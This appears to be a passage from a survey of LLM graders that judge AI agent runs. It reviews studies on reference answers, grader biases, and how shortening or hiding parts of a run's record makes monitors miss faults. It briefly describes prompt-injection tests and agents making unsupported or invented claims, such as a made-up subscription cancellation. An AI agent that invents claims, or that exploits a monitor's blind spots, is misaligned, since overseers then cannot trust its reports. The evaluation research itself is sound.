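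Two other studies support this. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that models given a reference answer could judge accurately even on questions they had first answered wrongly. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of its authors rated answers to legal questions using the official answer and the relevant documents. They agreed at a kappa of 0.88, which they attributed to this material rather than to specialist legal training. An LLM grader matched the human verdict on 88.3% of the answers, and in most of its errors it rejected answers that the raters had accepted.

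*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports worse results on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Three models scored between 70 and 74 points on the knowledge test, while the examining committee expected more than 90%. A language model's grades also diverged substantially from the committee's. This fits the pattern but does not establish it, because a model can do poorly on an exam and grade poorly for unrelated reasons.

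A reference helps less when a task has many acceptable results. Kumar and colleagues gave graders of news summaries a correct reference summary along with the original article. The article alone had raised precision (the share of complaints that were justified), but adding the reference removed 82% of that gain. With the reference alone, balanced accuracy was 0.552, no better than the 0.565 of a grader given neither. Agent tasks often have many acceptable results too, so a grader given one successful run as a model answer may mark down other valid routes.

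### When checking is easier than doing

The opposing view is that a judge needn't be able to do the work, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

The advantage depends on what the answer contains. If someone claims instead that 8,053 has no such factors, a checker has nothing to multiply and has to repeat the search. Agents make both kinds of claims. "The refund went to gift card 7250692" is easy to check against the order, but "I found no other affected orders" is hard to check without looking through the orders again.

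Kumar and colleagues offer some evidence for the optimistic view. They built a checker around a small entailment model, which only checks whether one statement follows from another and cannot write an answer. Given the source, it found 92.7% of the errors, against 91.5% for a language model with the same source, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It worked where it could match a claim to a passage, but on summaries, where the wording departs from the source, its balanced accuracy was 0.522, close to chance.

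School essays differ because no passage settles how good an essay is. Christodoulou and Wheadon, who sell an AI marking service, report that its AI judges agree with human judges about which of two essays is better 82–83% of the time, while two humans agree about 85% of the time. These figures do not measure whether the models could write such essays themselves. Human judges still make 10% of the judgements in the service. In England, Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* confirms that exam boards may not use AI as the only means of deciding a student's mark.

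These results are compatible with *No Free Labels*. A grader can check work it could not do when it has something to check against, such as a source passage or a verified answer. Otherwise it may have to solve the problem first. One of the finance questions concerns a two-year lease on some telephones, with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000. Accounting rules allow a simplified treatment for low-value items, which spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years. Nine months fall in the first accounting year, so that year's expense is $7,875. The customer has paid $3,000 of it, leaving $4,875 to record as owing. A grader that sees these steps can check each one. If a developer removes them and leaves only "$4,875", the grader has to identify the exemption and do the calculation itself, which can be much harder.

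### Grasp of the standard

A judge can notice a fault and still misjudge how much it matters. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reproduces an answer from a Thai bar exam that three human examiners scored at 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave 1 objected that the candidate had left out the decisive provision, Section 1023/1. Three language models noticed the same omission but treated it as minor, giving scores of 5.5, 5.5 and 6. These scores are close to the average of the human marks, but no examiner gave a mark in that range. This is only one answer, but it shows that even when a grader has the evidence and sees the fault, the scoring standard can still be in dispute.

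In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) examined the problem on a larger scale in Rwanda. Local clinicians and five language models had answered community health workers' questions about clinical cases. The researchers drew 524 question-response pairs at random, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. Six general practitioners with three to five years' experience rated the responses from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including medical accuracy, likelihood of harm and fit with the local context. Two raters scored each response separately, then discussed any scores more than one point apart. The researchers dropped the 18 pairs on which the raters could not resolve their differences.

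Five models received the same rubric, with four examples of human scoring. A model counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score lay within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on 4 of the 11 criteria, the most of any model. MedGemma, a medical model, met it on 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1, and GPT-OSS on none. The figure for GPT-5 is 2 in the paper's results but 1 in its discussion. GPT-5 scored more harshly than the clinicians on 8 criteria, and Gemini scored more leniently on 8.

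No model was equivalent to the clinicians in scoring demographic bias, which is unfairness related to characteristics such as age, sex or ethnicity. Almost all the models gave every response a perfect score, while the clinicians saw problems in some. The models had the same questions and responses as the clinicians, so a shortened record cannot explain the gap. Williams and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the clinicians' knowledge of local practice, and suggest that adding Rwandan guidelines to the prompt might narrow them. Hume similarly argued that critics from another country misjudge a speech unless they put themselves in the position of its audience.

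The clinicians are an imperfect standard too. Even after their discussions, average kappa was 0.32 between pairs of clinicians, compared with 0.53 between pairs of models and 0.22 between a model and a clinician. Nobody had an independent record of the right answers, so the study can show where models depart from the local consensus but not who is right. The models cost about 12 cents per response, against $9.17 for a clinician, so a developer may accept some disagreement for rough screening.

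More specific criteria may reduce the disagreement. Williams and colleagues point to HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which clinicians wrote yes-or-no criteria for each case and GPT-4.1 reportedly matched human experts on all 34 criteria examined. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* had an LLM grader and physicians sort answers to surgical patients' questions into the same four categories. They agreed on 93.1% of the answers (kappa 0.852). These studies used different models and material, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference from the Rwanda results.

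Graders still seem to have difficulty judging what is missing. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a grader and a senior eye doctor reached a kappa of 0.788 on the accuracy of answers to patients but only 0.436 on completeness. To judge completeness, a grader has to know what a good answer would have contained.

### Preferences and panels

A grader can meet the standard on average and still favour certain kinds of work. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises research showing that models recognise and favour their own writing, and that they may also favour familiar-sounding text whichever model wrote it. Krumdick and colleagues found that graders passed wrong answers more often when the answers were the graders' own. The gap was widest when the grader had no reference answer or used its own as the reference, and a human reference reduced it.

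The clearest preference in the Rwanda study was for longer answers. With each standard step in length, the odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of 1.20 for the clinicians and for GPT-5, 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini, although the prompt had told the models to ignore length. The clinicians' bias towards answers by other clinicians was stronger than their preference for length, with an odds ratio of 2.65. A model grader might therefore judge human work against AI work more fairly than a clinician would, provided that the answers have similar lengths.

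A grader that sees an agent's final reply but not its actions has little to judge besides the writing. Graders also tend to score generously when they see one response on its own. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 graders on a sample of 5,000 prompts and their responses, without reference answers. The scores clustered near the top of the scale and changed from one run to the next.

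Hume proposed correcting for the defects of individual critics by relying on the joint verdict of good ones, and developers sometimes combine several graders for the same reason. This works poorly if the graders make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors made on HealthBench by a decision model, a cheaper alternative to an LLM grader. Three LLM graders repeated the error in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with the 27.5% expected if errors were independent. Across the paper's datasets, the median of the three never beat the most accurate single grader, although the researchers chose that grader after seeing the results.

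In Rwanda, the best panel matched the clinicians on 5 criteria, one more than Claude alone. But the researchers had set that panel's weights to fit the clinicians' scores, and a panel with equal weights matched the clinicians on only one criterion. Hume's proposal assumes critics who already have all five qualities. Adding graders can't remove a blind spot they all share, such as the one for demographic bias.

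### Knowing when the evidence falls short

A grader without enough evidence does least harm if it declines to give a verdict. If it gives one anyway, another model that acts on it can make its work worse. In an instruction-following test by Kumar and colleagues, a model's first answers met 84% of the constraints in its instructions. After the model revised them using comments from a grader that had not seen the task, the share fell to 70%. It rose to 87% when the model was told to revise without any comments, and to 90% when it was given an accurate list of the failures.

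Hiding the whole task is an extreme condition, so the researchers also ran an exploratory version in which the grader saw the user's request but not the constraints. This happens in practice when a company puts its rules in the agent's instructions and sends the grader only the conversation. The grader's comments did nearly as much damage in this version as when the whole task was hidden.

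## Experiments that change only how much of the run the grader sees

To measure how shortening a record affects grading, a researcher has to keep the run, the criterion and the grader the same and change only the record. Sheshanarayana and Goli did this by hiding part of each finished run. Mohammadi planted faults in correct runs and showed a grader either every step or only the request and the final reply. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, also compared a grader with and without the log, but they changed the question at the same time, so any difference could come from either change.

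### Hiding part of a finished run

Sheshanarayana and Goli used 2,203 items from four benchmarks. In 250 items from AgentProcessBench, the grader judged a single message in a run. In 758 from ATBench, it judged whether a run was safe, and in another 441 it chose the better of two runs. The remaining 754, from AgentDojo, tested prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page. An agent passed only if it completed the user's request and took no unauthorised action because of the hidden instructions.

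Software built each shortened record by replacing a stretch of the stored run with a marker. For bundled operations, the stretch held at least two tool calls with their results, and the marker presented them as one higher-level action. For delegation, it held at least one call, which the marker presented as another agent's work. For compaction, the marker replaced earlier history and left the most recent steps visible, including the last tool call and its result. The software then put the original events back to create a restored record. It never reran an agent or used the correct verdict to choose what to hide.

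Seven models from the Gemini, GPT-OSS, Gemma and Llama families graded these records under four protocols. A direct grader gave its verdict at once. An evidence-checking grader first decided whether the visible record was sufficient, and had to abstain if it was not. An evidence-requesting grader could ask to see what was behind one marker before deciding. A two-stage grader audited the evidence-checking grader's verdict against the same record.

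The main measure is the share of verdicts correct on the full record that became wrong or disappeared on the shortened one. The paper calls the survival of a correct verdict "verification transport". Overall, 31.0% of correct verdicts failed when the record bundled operations, 30.9% when it hid delegated work and 20.3% when it left out earlier history. The table splits these failures into wrong and missing verdicts, as percentages of the verdicts that were correct on the full record.

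| Protocol | Bundled: wrong | Bundled: missing | Delegated: wrong | Delegated: missing | Compacted: wrong | Compacted: missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 15.8 | 0.7 | 16.5 | 0.8 | 13.2 | 0.9 |
| Evidence-checking | 10.6 | 24.0 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| Evidence-requesting | 17.5 | 7.5 | 16.5 | 7.0 | 13.2 | 5.0 |
| Two-stage | 9.4 | 39.9 | 9.2 | 41.0 | 11.6 | 19.1 |
| All protocols | 13.4 | 17.7 | 13.2 | 17.7 | 12.2 | 8.0 |

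Compaction looks milder mainly because graders abstained less often. They gave wrong verdicts almost as often as with the other two kinds of shortening. The last steps of the run were still visible, which may have made an incomplete record look sufficient.

### Why direct graders err and evidence-checking graders abstain

The difference follows largely from the prompts. The direct prompt describes when a run should pass or fail, and instructs the grader not to assume that hidden steps were good or bad. A direct grader that can't see the decisive step still has to choose pass or fail. The evidence-checking prompt adds a third option, which the grader must choose when the record is insufficient.

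When direct graders had to choose, they leaned towards passing. On ATBench and AgentDojo, the two benchmarks with a clear good and bad verdict, they passed 41.3% of the bad runs from the shortened records after correctly rejecting them on the full record, but rejected only 6.6% of the good runs they had correctly passed. This is probably because hiding steps can remove the only sign of a fault, whereas a sound run still looks sound with fewer visible steps. Passing a bad run is the worse error for a developer screening agents for unsafe behaviour.

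Letting graders abstain reduced the problem but did not remove it. Evidence-checking graders still passed 29.4% of the bad runs they had correctly rejected before. They also gave verdicts on 80.4% of the shortened records, compared with 97.0% of the full ones.

How bad an abstention is depends on what the developer needs. When the record bundled operations, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.4% of its correct verdicts on AgentDojo runs when grading directly and 95.2% under the evidence-checking protocol. Most of the larger loss was probably abstention, since missing verdicts made up 91.4% of the same model's failures under the two-stage protocol. The direct grader did far better by this measure, but abstaining may have been the only verdict the record supported, because a grader that cannot see part of a run often can't rule out an unauthorised action in it.

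On shortened records, the two-stage graders' second stage, which audited the first verdict without any new information about the run, did more harm than good. It fixed 8.7% of the first-stage verdicts that were wrong or missing and spoiled 28.5% of those that were correct.

The evidence-requesting graders could ask for the missing facts, but did so in 43.3% of cases with bundled operations, 44.5% with delegated work and only 24.3% with compacted history. Compared with direct graders, they passed fewer of the bad runs they had previously rejected (26.2%) but rejected more of the good runs they had previously passed (13.1%). Their overall rate of wrong verdicts was no lower. Restoring the evidence without waiting for a request repaired most failures, so the problem seems to be how graders decide whether to ask. An instruction in the prompt not to ask merely because of uncertainty may have contributed.

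These comparisons between protocols are approximate because each protocol starts from its own set of correct verdicts. If a protocol judges only the easy runs correctly from the full record, its test on the shortened record is easier.

### How much of the loss comes from missing evidence

Restoring the original events recovered 85.5% of the failed verdicts and spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived. Sheshanarayana and Goli also ran two controls with two models on two of the benchmarks. In the first, they hid about a quarter, a half or three-quarters of the evidence in the chosen stretch. In the second, they took failed verdicts and tried three remedies: asking again with the same shortened record, adding the names of the hidden actions and tools in order, and restoring everything.

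| Benchmark and grader | Failed, a quarter hidden | Failed, three-quarters hidden | Recovered by asking again | Recovered by names only | Recovered by full restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentProcessBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 31.4% | 22.5% | 42.8% | 80.0% |
| AgentProcessBench, GPT-OSS 120B | 21.5% | 29.6% | 24.6% | 34.0% | 82.5% |
| ATBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7% | 21.1% | 33.1% | 53.9% | 81.9% |
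| ATBench, GPT-OSS 120B | 16.9% | 22.9% | 30.2% | 47.2% | 73.6% |

The names-only remedy resembles a common form of shortened record, a list of actions without their arguments or results. It recovered 9 to 21 percentage points more than asking again. Full restoration added another 26 to 49 points, so most of what the graders needed was in the contents of the calls.

The other columns suggest that some failures had little to do with missing evidence. Hiding three times as much of the run raised the failure rate by only 3 to 8 percentage points. Asking the graders again, with no new information and the models' randomness set to its minimum, recovered between a fifth and a third of the failures.

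The published rates allow a rough estimate of this instability. With bundled operations, 31.0% of correct verdicts failed and restoration recovered 87.9% of those, leaving 3.8% of the original total lost. Of the 69.0% that had survived bundling, 5.3% failed after restoration, which is another 3.7% of the original total. So about 7% of the correct verdicts were lost even with all the evidence restored. The same calculation gives about 8% for both delegation and compaction. If this is the background rate, missing evidence accounts for roughly 23 percentage points of the loss for bundling and delegation, and 12 for compaction. A second grading of the untouched full record would have measured the background rate directly.

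A harder problem is that many of the correct verdicts may have been lucky. On ATBench, most combinations of model and protocol had a balanced accuracy between 51% and 66% on the full record, where guessing would give 50%. Suppose a grader can work out the right verdict for 16 runs in 100 and guesses on the other 84, getting 42 of them right, for an accuracy of 58%. If any change to the record made it guess again on those 84, it would lose 21 of its 58 correct verdicts, or 36%, even if the change hid nothing relevant.

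Successful restoration doesn't rule this out. With randomness at its minimum, a model given almost the original text again will tend to return to its original verdict, whether that verdict was well founded or lucky. Recovery shows that the change in the record caused the change in the verdict, but not that the grader understood the evidence in the first place.

Weak graders can also make the failure rate look too low. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a balanced accuracy of only 56.9% as a direct grader on ATBench but lost just 10.9% of its correct verdicts to bundling. A grader that gives nearly every run the same verdict will keep that verdict whatever the record contains. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, flagged almost every run in Mohammadi's experiment and would score very well on verification transport.

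The results for direct graders on AgentDojo are easier to trust, because most of them had a balanced accuracy of about 75% on the full record. Six of the seven lost between 6% and 15% of their correct verdicts when the record bundled operations. The seventh, Llama 4 Maverick, had a lower accuracy of 60.4% and lost 21.8%. A developer with a reasonably accurate direct grader might therefore expect smaller losses than the headline figure of 31%, although the task and the amount of evidence hidden also matter.

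The compaction result of 20.3% may not carry over to services that have a model summarise the history instead of deleting it. A summary might preserve the fact a grader needs, or it might contain a false statement that the grader then accepts, so the figure could be too high or too low for these services.

### Detection rates without a matched sound run

Hiding evidence from an existing run shows whether the verdict changes, but not whether the grader was responding to the fault itself. To test that, Mohammadi made each faulty run from a sound one, so that the pair differed only in the fault and its direct consequences.

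The setting is a simulated support desk with seven tools. Its written procedure requires an agent to identify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm eligibility. The agent must then refund exactly the authorised amount or pass the case to a person, and reply to the customer. A script carries out this procedure correctly. To create a faulty run, a program changes one step and replays the whole sequence, so the simulation produces the tool results and nobody writes them by hand. The simulation allows refunds without an eligibility check, because if it blocked them there would be no such fault to detect.

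The resulting set had 100 sound runs and 50 runs for each of six faults. The main grader was Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small model from 2024. In one condition it was given only the request and the reply, and judged whether the reply resolved the case. In the other it was given every step and had to check each against the procedure. The table gives the share of faulty runs the grader flagged, with paired discrimination in brackets.

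| Fault | Does the reply change? | Reply only | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Stops before resolving the case | Yes | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
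| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |
| None (false alarms on sound runs) | | 33% | 0% |

On the first four faults, the reply-only grader received the same text for the faulty run as for its sound original, so its zero paired discrimination follows from the theoretical limit on detection. The useful finding is that its detection rates still looked impressive. An evaluator who tested it only on unauthorised refunds would have reported that it caught about three-quarters of them.

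Those rates came from the grader's tendency to flag certain kinds of cases. Among the sound runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 cases where the shop had already paid. It flagged none of the 50 cases in which the agent correctly referred the customer to a person for other reasons. The two faults with the highest detection rates could occur only in runs that ended in a refund, which the grader tended to flag with or without a fault.

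Separating faults that spoil the outcome from those that leave it intact, as some evaluators do, does not solve the problem. The reply-only grader flagged 84% of the faults that spoiled the outcome, with a paired discrimination of +0.39, and 45% of the others, with a paired discrimination of +0.05. Of its 105 flags on outcome-spoiling faults, 55 were on runs whose replies were identical to those in the original runs without the fault.

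Given all the steps, the same model flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 sound runs. The fuller record helped much more here than Sheshanarayana and Goli found, partly because the runs were short, the procedure was explicit, and each fault broke it at a single step. However, 100 sound runs are too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%.

### Separating the record from the instruction

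The two graders in that comparison saw different amounts of the run and also had different instructions, one to judge the reply and the other to check each step. Mohammadi therefore ran all four combinations of view and instructions, after publishing his predictions and planned comparisons. He added 41 sound originals that the first experiment had not graded, so that every faulty version could be compared with its original.

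| What the grader saw | What it had to do | False alarms | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 22.7% | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 15.6% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

The grader needed the steps to catch faults that left no sign in the reply, whatever its instructions. The instructions did affect how much it used the steps. When asked only about the reply, the grader with all the steps still flagged all 100 runs with an unchecked or unauthorised refund, 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product, and only 6 of the 50 repeated order look-ups. It seems to have treated wrongly handled money as a reason to reject the reply, while ignoring pointless or failed look-ups that had not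 affected the result.

Showing the grader the extra steps made no measurable difference to how well it caught faults that did appear in the reply. Invented promises were the hardest to catch. The program had added one of four sentences to an otherwise correct reply. In one run, the added sentence claimed that the agent had also cancelled the customer's subscription, though no step mentioned a subscription. The grader that had to check each step checked all six, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

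In the first experiment, this grader caught the promise of a €10 voucher all 8 times but the other three promises only once in 42 runs. A keyword search found that its explanations discussed the reply in 39 of the 41 misses, and in 11 they named the invented content and accepted it. Its prompt contained the rule against unsupported statements and everything needed to apply it. A developer who gives a grader the full transcript therefore still has to test whether it compares the reply with the steps. A majority vote of three gradings tripled the cost without a measurable gain, because for 32 of the 42 promises that the vote missed, none of the three had flagged the run.

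The second experiment also showed that a grader can be unstable when it lacks evidence. Mohammadi used the same model and prompts as before, but a newer version of the software that runs the model. The grader that saw all the steps changed its verdict on 8 of the original 400 runs, while the reply-only grader changed its verdict on 111. The reply-only grader's detection rates on the four faults that left the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, but its paired discrimination stayed at zero. An evaluator who tracked only detection might have concluded that the software update had made the grader worse.

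Elkoussy and Perez changed both the record the grader saw and the question it answered. Three agents that could list folders and open files answered 160 questions about where a function or class was defined in 16 collections of Python code. This produced 1,917 usable runs across two different prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded each answer twice, once with the log to judge whether the tool results supported every claim, and once without it to judge whether the answer was correct.

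A correct answer may be unsupported, so the two grades could differ even if the grader made no mistakes. Under the ordinary prompt, about half the answers from each of the two larger agents were correct but named something the agent had not seen in any file it opened. The agents may have remembered the code from training. To isolate the effect of the log, the researchers would have had to ask the same question in both conditions, as Mohammadi did.

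The results without the log still show how well a grader can judge answers from general knowledge. The published rates imply that, under the ordinary prompt, the grader accepted about 35% of the correct answers from the largest agent, Qwen3.5-397B, and 5% of the wrong ones. For the smallest agent, Qwen3.5-9B, it accepted about a third of both. It could partly separate right from wrong answers for the largest agent but hardly at all for the smallest, although both had answered the same questions.

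### When one verdict dominates

Elkoussy and Perez compared the grader that saw the log with a simple program. The program counted an answer as supported if every file path, function name and identifier in it appeared in a file the agent had opened. The grader and the program agreed on 77.6% of the answers, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.09.

The two figures fit together because both methods rejected most answers. The grader counted 6.4% as supported and the program 20.9%. If their verdicts had been unrelated, they would still have agreed about three-quarters of the time:

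chance agreement = (0.064 × 0.209) + (0.936 × 0.791) ≈ 0.754

κ = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) ≈ 0.09

These figures also determine roughly how often each pair of verdicts occurred:

| | Program: supported | Program: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: supported | 2.5% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Grader: unsupported | 18.4% | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Total | 20.9% | 79.1% | 100% |

The paper concludes that the grader treated passing the program's test as necessary but not sufficient, but the table doesn't support this. About six in ten of the answers the grader accepted had failed the test. If the grader had required answers to pass, the upper right cell would be empty and agreement would have been 85.5%.

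The low kappa shows that the two methods disagree about support, but not which one is wrong, because neither is a reliable reference for the other. The program passes any answer that names nothing, so an agent can pass by saying it doesn't know. When the researchers told the agents to rely only on files they had read, 91.7% of Qwen3.5-397B's passing answers were refusals. The program also passes an answer that names the wrong file, as long as the agent opened that file, because it looks only for names and doesn't check what the answer claims about them.

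Pooling the agents' results hid part of this disagreement. Under the ordinary prompt, the two methods agreed on more than 97% of the answers from each of the larger agents, because both rejected nearly all of those answers. They agreed on only 53.9% of the answers from Qwen3.5-9B, about half of which the program accepted.

Three-quarters of the runs in Mohammadi's experiment were faulty, so Llama 3.1 8B earned an F1 score of 0.852 by flagging nearly everything. The reply-only Qwen grader scored 0.712, even though it could detect some faults. Llama's paired discrimination was −0.01, so its verdicts were useless for telling faulty runs from sound ones. Yet it named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so it had extracted some information from the record. A different prompt might have produced usable verdicts, but the study used only one.

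Faulty runs are usually much rarer in ordinary use than in a test set. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty. At the rates in the first experiment, the reply-only grader would flag about 31 of them and about 314 of the 950 sound runs. Its precision would be 0.09, meaning that about 1 in 11 flagged runs would be faulty, compared with 1 in 20 runs picked at random.

The grader that saw all the steps raised no false alarms on the 100 sound runs, so its precision would be perfect at its observed rates. But those runs are also consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%, which would lower its precision to 0.55. When faults are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce as many wrong flags as right ones, so a developer who plans to block releases based on such a grader's verdict needs many more sound runs in the test set.

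### Planted faults and an agent's own faults

The program planted all six faults equally often, but a real agent may commit some of them rarely or never. To test this, Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B act as the support agent in 60 runs. Coded rules and a check of the outcome found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped before resolving the case. The rules could also have detected skipped eligibility checks, unauthorised amounts and invented product codes, but found none. They could not detect invented promises or unnecessary look-ups.

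On these runs, the advantage of seeing the steps disappeared. The reply-only grader flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs and 18 of the 47 that the rules had passed. The grader that checked every step flagged 6 of the faulty runs and 4 of the passed ones. The percentage of faulty runs flagged exceeded the percentage of passed runs flagged by about 46 points with only the reply and 38 with all the steps. With 13 faulty runs, that difference is too small to interpret. The same model was both agent and grader, and a model may grade its own work more favourably.

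In all seven faulty runs that the step-checking grader missed, the agent looked up the order and then sent a reply that read like a resolution. The grader had caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops, which were easier to recognise because they all ended with the same message saying that the agent was looking into the matter.

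## When a selected record serves as well as the full one

Mohammadi's correct runs had six steps, few enough for a grader to check one by one. Many agent runs are far longer, and the evidence of a fault may be one field in one of dozens of tool results. A real grader, unlike an ideal reader, might overlook that field in the full record, and so may do better with a shorter record that still includes it.

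### Accuracy and the length of a run

Most measurements of how record length affects models come from a narrower task than grading, in which the model receives a failed run and must name the step that caused the failure. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, gave seven general-purpose models 869 such runs. The models named the right step in 41.5% to 52.5% of customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and in 7.0% to 17.4% of coding runs, which averaged 120. Another method for the same task, presented in *DeFA* (2026), found the right step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps but only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130.

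Part of this decline comes from the measure, because a random guess has a 1 in 29 chance of being right on a 29-step run but 1 in 120 on a 120-step run. The kind of task matters too, since the same seven models scored only 20.4% to 34.7% on information-seeking runs that also averaged 29 steps.

Longer runs also contain more errors. Annotators in a study by Qi and colleagues found 381 errors in 50 failed runs. Only one error in each run counted as the cause of the failure, and the agents later repaired 62% of the others. A model looking for the cause therefore has to rule out several real mistakes that did no lasting harm, which is hard even with a short record.

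Other results are less clear-cut, and suggest that length makes grading harder by an amount that varies with the model and the question. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), a small model's accuracy showed no steady relation to length on automatically generated runs, although it had particular trouble finding the exact step in very long hand-crafted ones. On the longest quarter of runs in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models lost more accuracy in finding the first error than in judging individual steps, and the leading models generally lost less than smaller open ones. A Gemini model stayed fairly stable with its reasoning mode on, but lost a lot of accuracy with it off.

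### Extracting the evidence first

*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of full and selected records. It is a benchmark of 220 web tasks in English and Korean that tests whether an agent's answer is supported by what the agent saw. In one run, a user asked what the health site WebMD says about burnout. The agent replied that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, but the page it had reached showed only loosely related search results, such as "Diabetes Burnout".

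The grader first lists the visible text and relevant visual details in the screenshots. It then matches items on this list to the agent's claims and to a set of required checks written by people. Finally, it decides whether the items support the claims and satisfy the checks.

The same grader model, scoring the same runs, agreed with human labels 89% to 97% of the time when it used the extracted evidence and 58% to 72% of the time when it used the raw screenshots. Extracted evidence did better in every length group, so long runs can't be the only reason for the difference. Extraction also turns pictures into text, which may be easier for the model to compare with a written claim.

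The method assumes that the decisive evidence can be put into words. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the extracted list left out the visual details, so the later stages had nothing to match the claim against. Most disagreements with the human labels were on tasks that depended on visual cues. The grader also has to process the screenshots once to make the list, so the method may not reduce cost even though it improves accuracy.

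### Choosing screenshots

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebJudge, a grader developed for a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites. WebJudge keeps only some of the screenshots. A model first lists the key points of the task, such as the location and minimum rating in a restaurant search. It then describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. The final verdict uses the key points, the list of actions and the screenshots that score above a threshold. *FocusMem* (2026) gives the official settings as a minimum relevance of 3 and a maximum of 50 screenshots.

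WebJudge agreed with human judgements about 85% of the time, substantially more often than the earlier methods that Xue and colleagues tested. One of those methods used only the last screenshot. Another, from the WebVoyager benchmark, used every screenshot and the agent's final reply, but not the list of actions. Because WebJudge uses the list of actions and not the final reply, its advantage over the WebVoyager method can't be credited to screenshot selection alone.

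Selecting screenshots gives the final grader less to read but increases the number of model calls, because each screenshot needs its own rating. To reduce the calls to a large model, Xue and colleagues trained a small model to do the rating, which leaves two large-model calls per run, whatever the run's length.

WebJudge assumes that a failure will appear as an unmet requirement from the task description, and that a model can judge each screenshot's relevance in isolation. This works better for checking whether the agent completed the task than for detecting side effects. If an agent buys something the user didn't ask for, the screenshot of that purchase may get a low relevance score, leaving the purchase recorded only in the list of actions.

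Leaving out the final reply also has a drawback. Xue and colleagues left it out partly because some agents don't return one and partly because invented statements in replies misled the grader. But a grader that never reads the reply can't catch those statements. It would miss the false claim about WebMD, which appeared only in the agent's answer.

### Fitting a run to a fixed budget

*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, a Huawei system that fits every run into 50,000 characters and grades it with a single model call. Before grading, a language model uses tool results from past runs to write rules for recognising signs of trouble, such as particular error messages. Ordinary software then applies the rules to each new run and marks every step "ok", "warning" or "error".

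The software shortens the run in three stages. It first rewrites bulky tool results in a more compact format. Next, it replaces text that repeats an earlier step with a reference to that step. If the run is still too long, it divides the remaining space among the steps. Let ℓ be the length of a step's result after the first two stages, and M the minimum length set for the step's status, which is lowest for "ok" and highest for "error". The length c that the step finally gets must satisfy:

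min(ℓ, M) ≤ c ≤ ℓ

The combined length of the results must also fit the budget. The software cuts the longest "ok" results first, and cuts warnings and then errors only if the total is still too long. Suppose the budget is 4,000 characters and a run has two "ok" results of 6,000 and 1,000 characters and an "error" result of 2,000. The software would cut the first result to 1,000 characters and leave the other two whole. Within a result, it keeps the passages most similar to the task and the step's input, and avoids passages that repeat one another.

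Phan and colleagues tested the system on 73 failed runs in which people had marked where the failures occurred. They compared it with AgentRx, which makes several model calls per run. Both used GPT-5-mini. The table counts a predicted step as a match if it lies within three steps of a marked failure, and covers only runs in which the method reported a failure.

| | AgentRx | LiteTrajEval |
|---|---|---|
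| Failures matched, 44 multi-agent runs | 45% | 83% |
| Failures matched, 29 retail runs | 59% | 82% |
| Total cost | $2.46 | $0.42 |
| Total time | 4 hours 27 minutes | 31 minutes |

Phan and colleagues didn't give the same grader the whole run, so the better results could come from its prompt or rubric, and the budget may even have reduced accuracy somewhat. The retail runs are a weak test of the budget because they averaged only 35,870 characters before any shortening. The multi-agent runs averaged 82,607 characters, and the longest had 360,899, of which the grader could see at most about 14%. Every run had failed, so the test can't measure a false-alarm rate.

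LiteTrajEval's selection rule relies on faults being near tool results that look wrong. Without the grader, the rules marked a warning or an error in 25 of the 44 multi-agent runs but only 9 of the 29 retail runs. The other 20 retail runs had no marks to show which results were more worth keeping.

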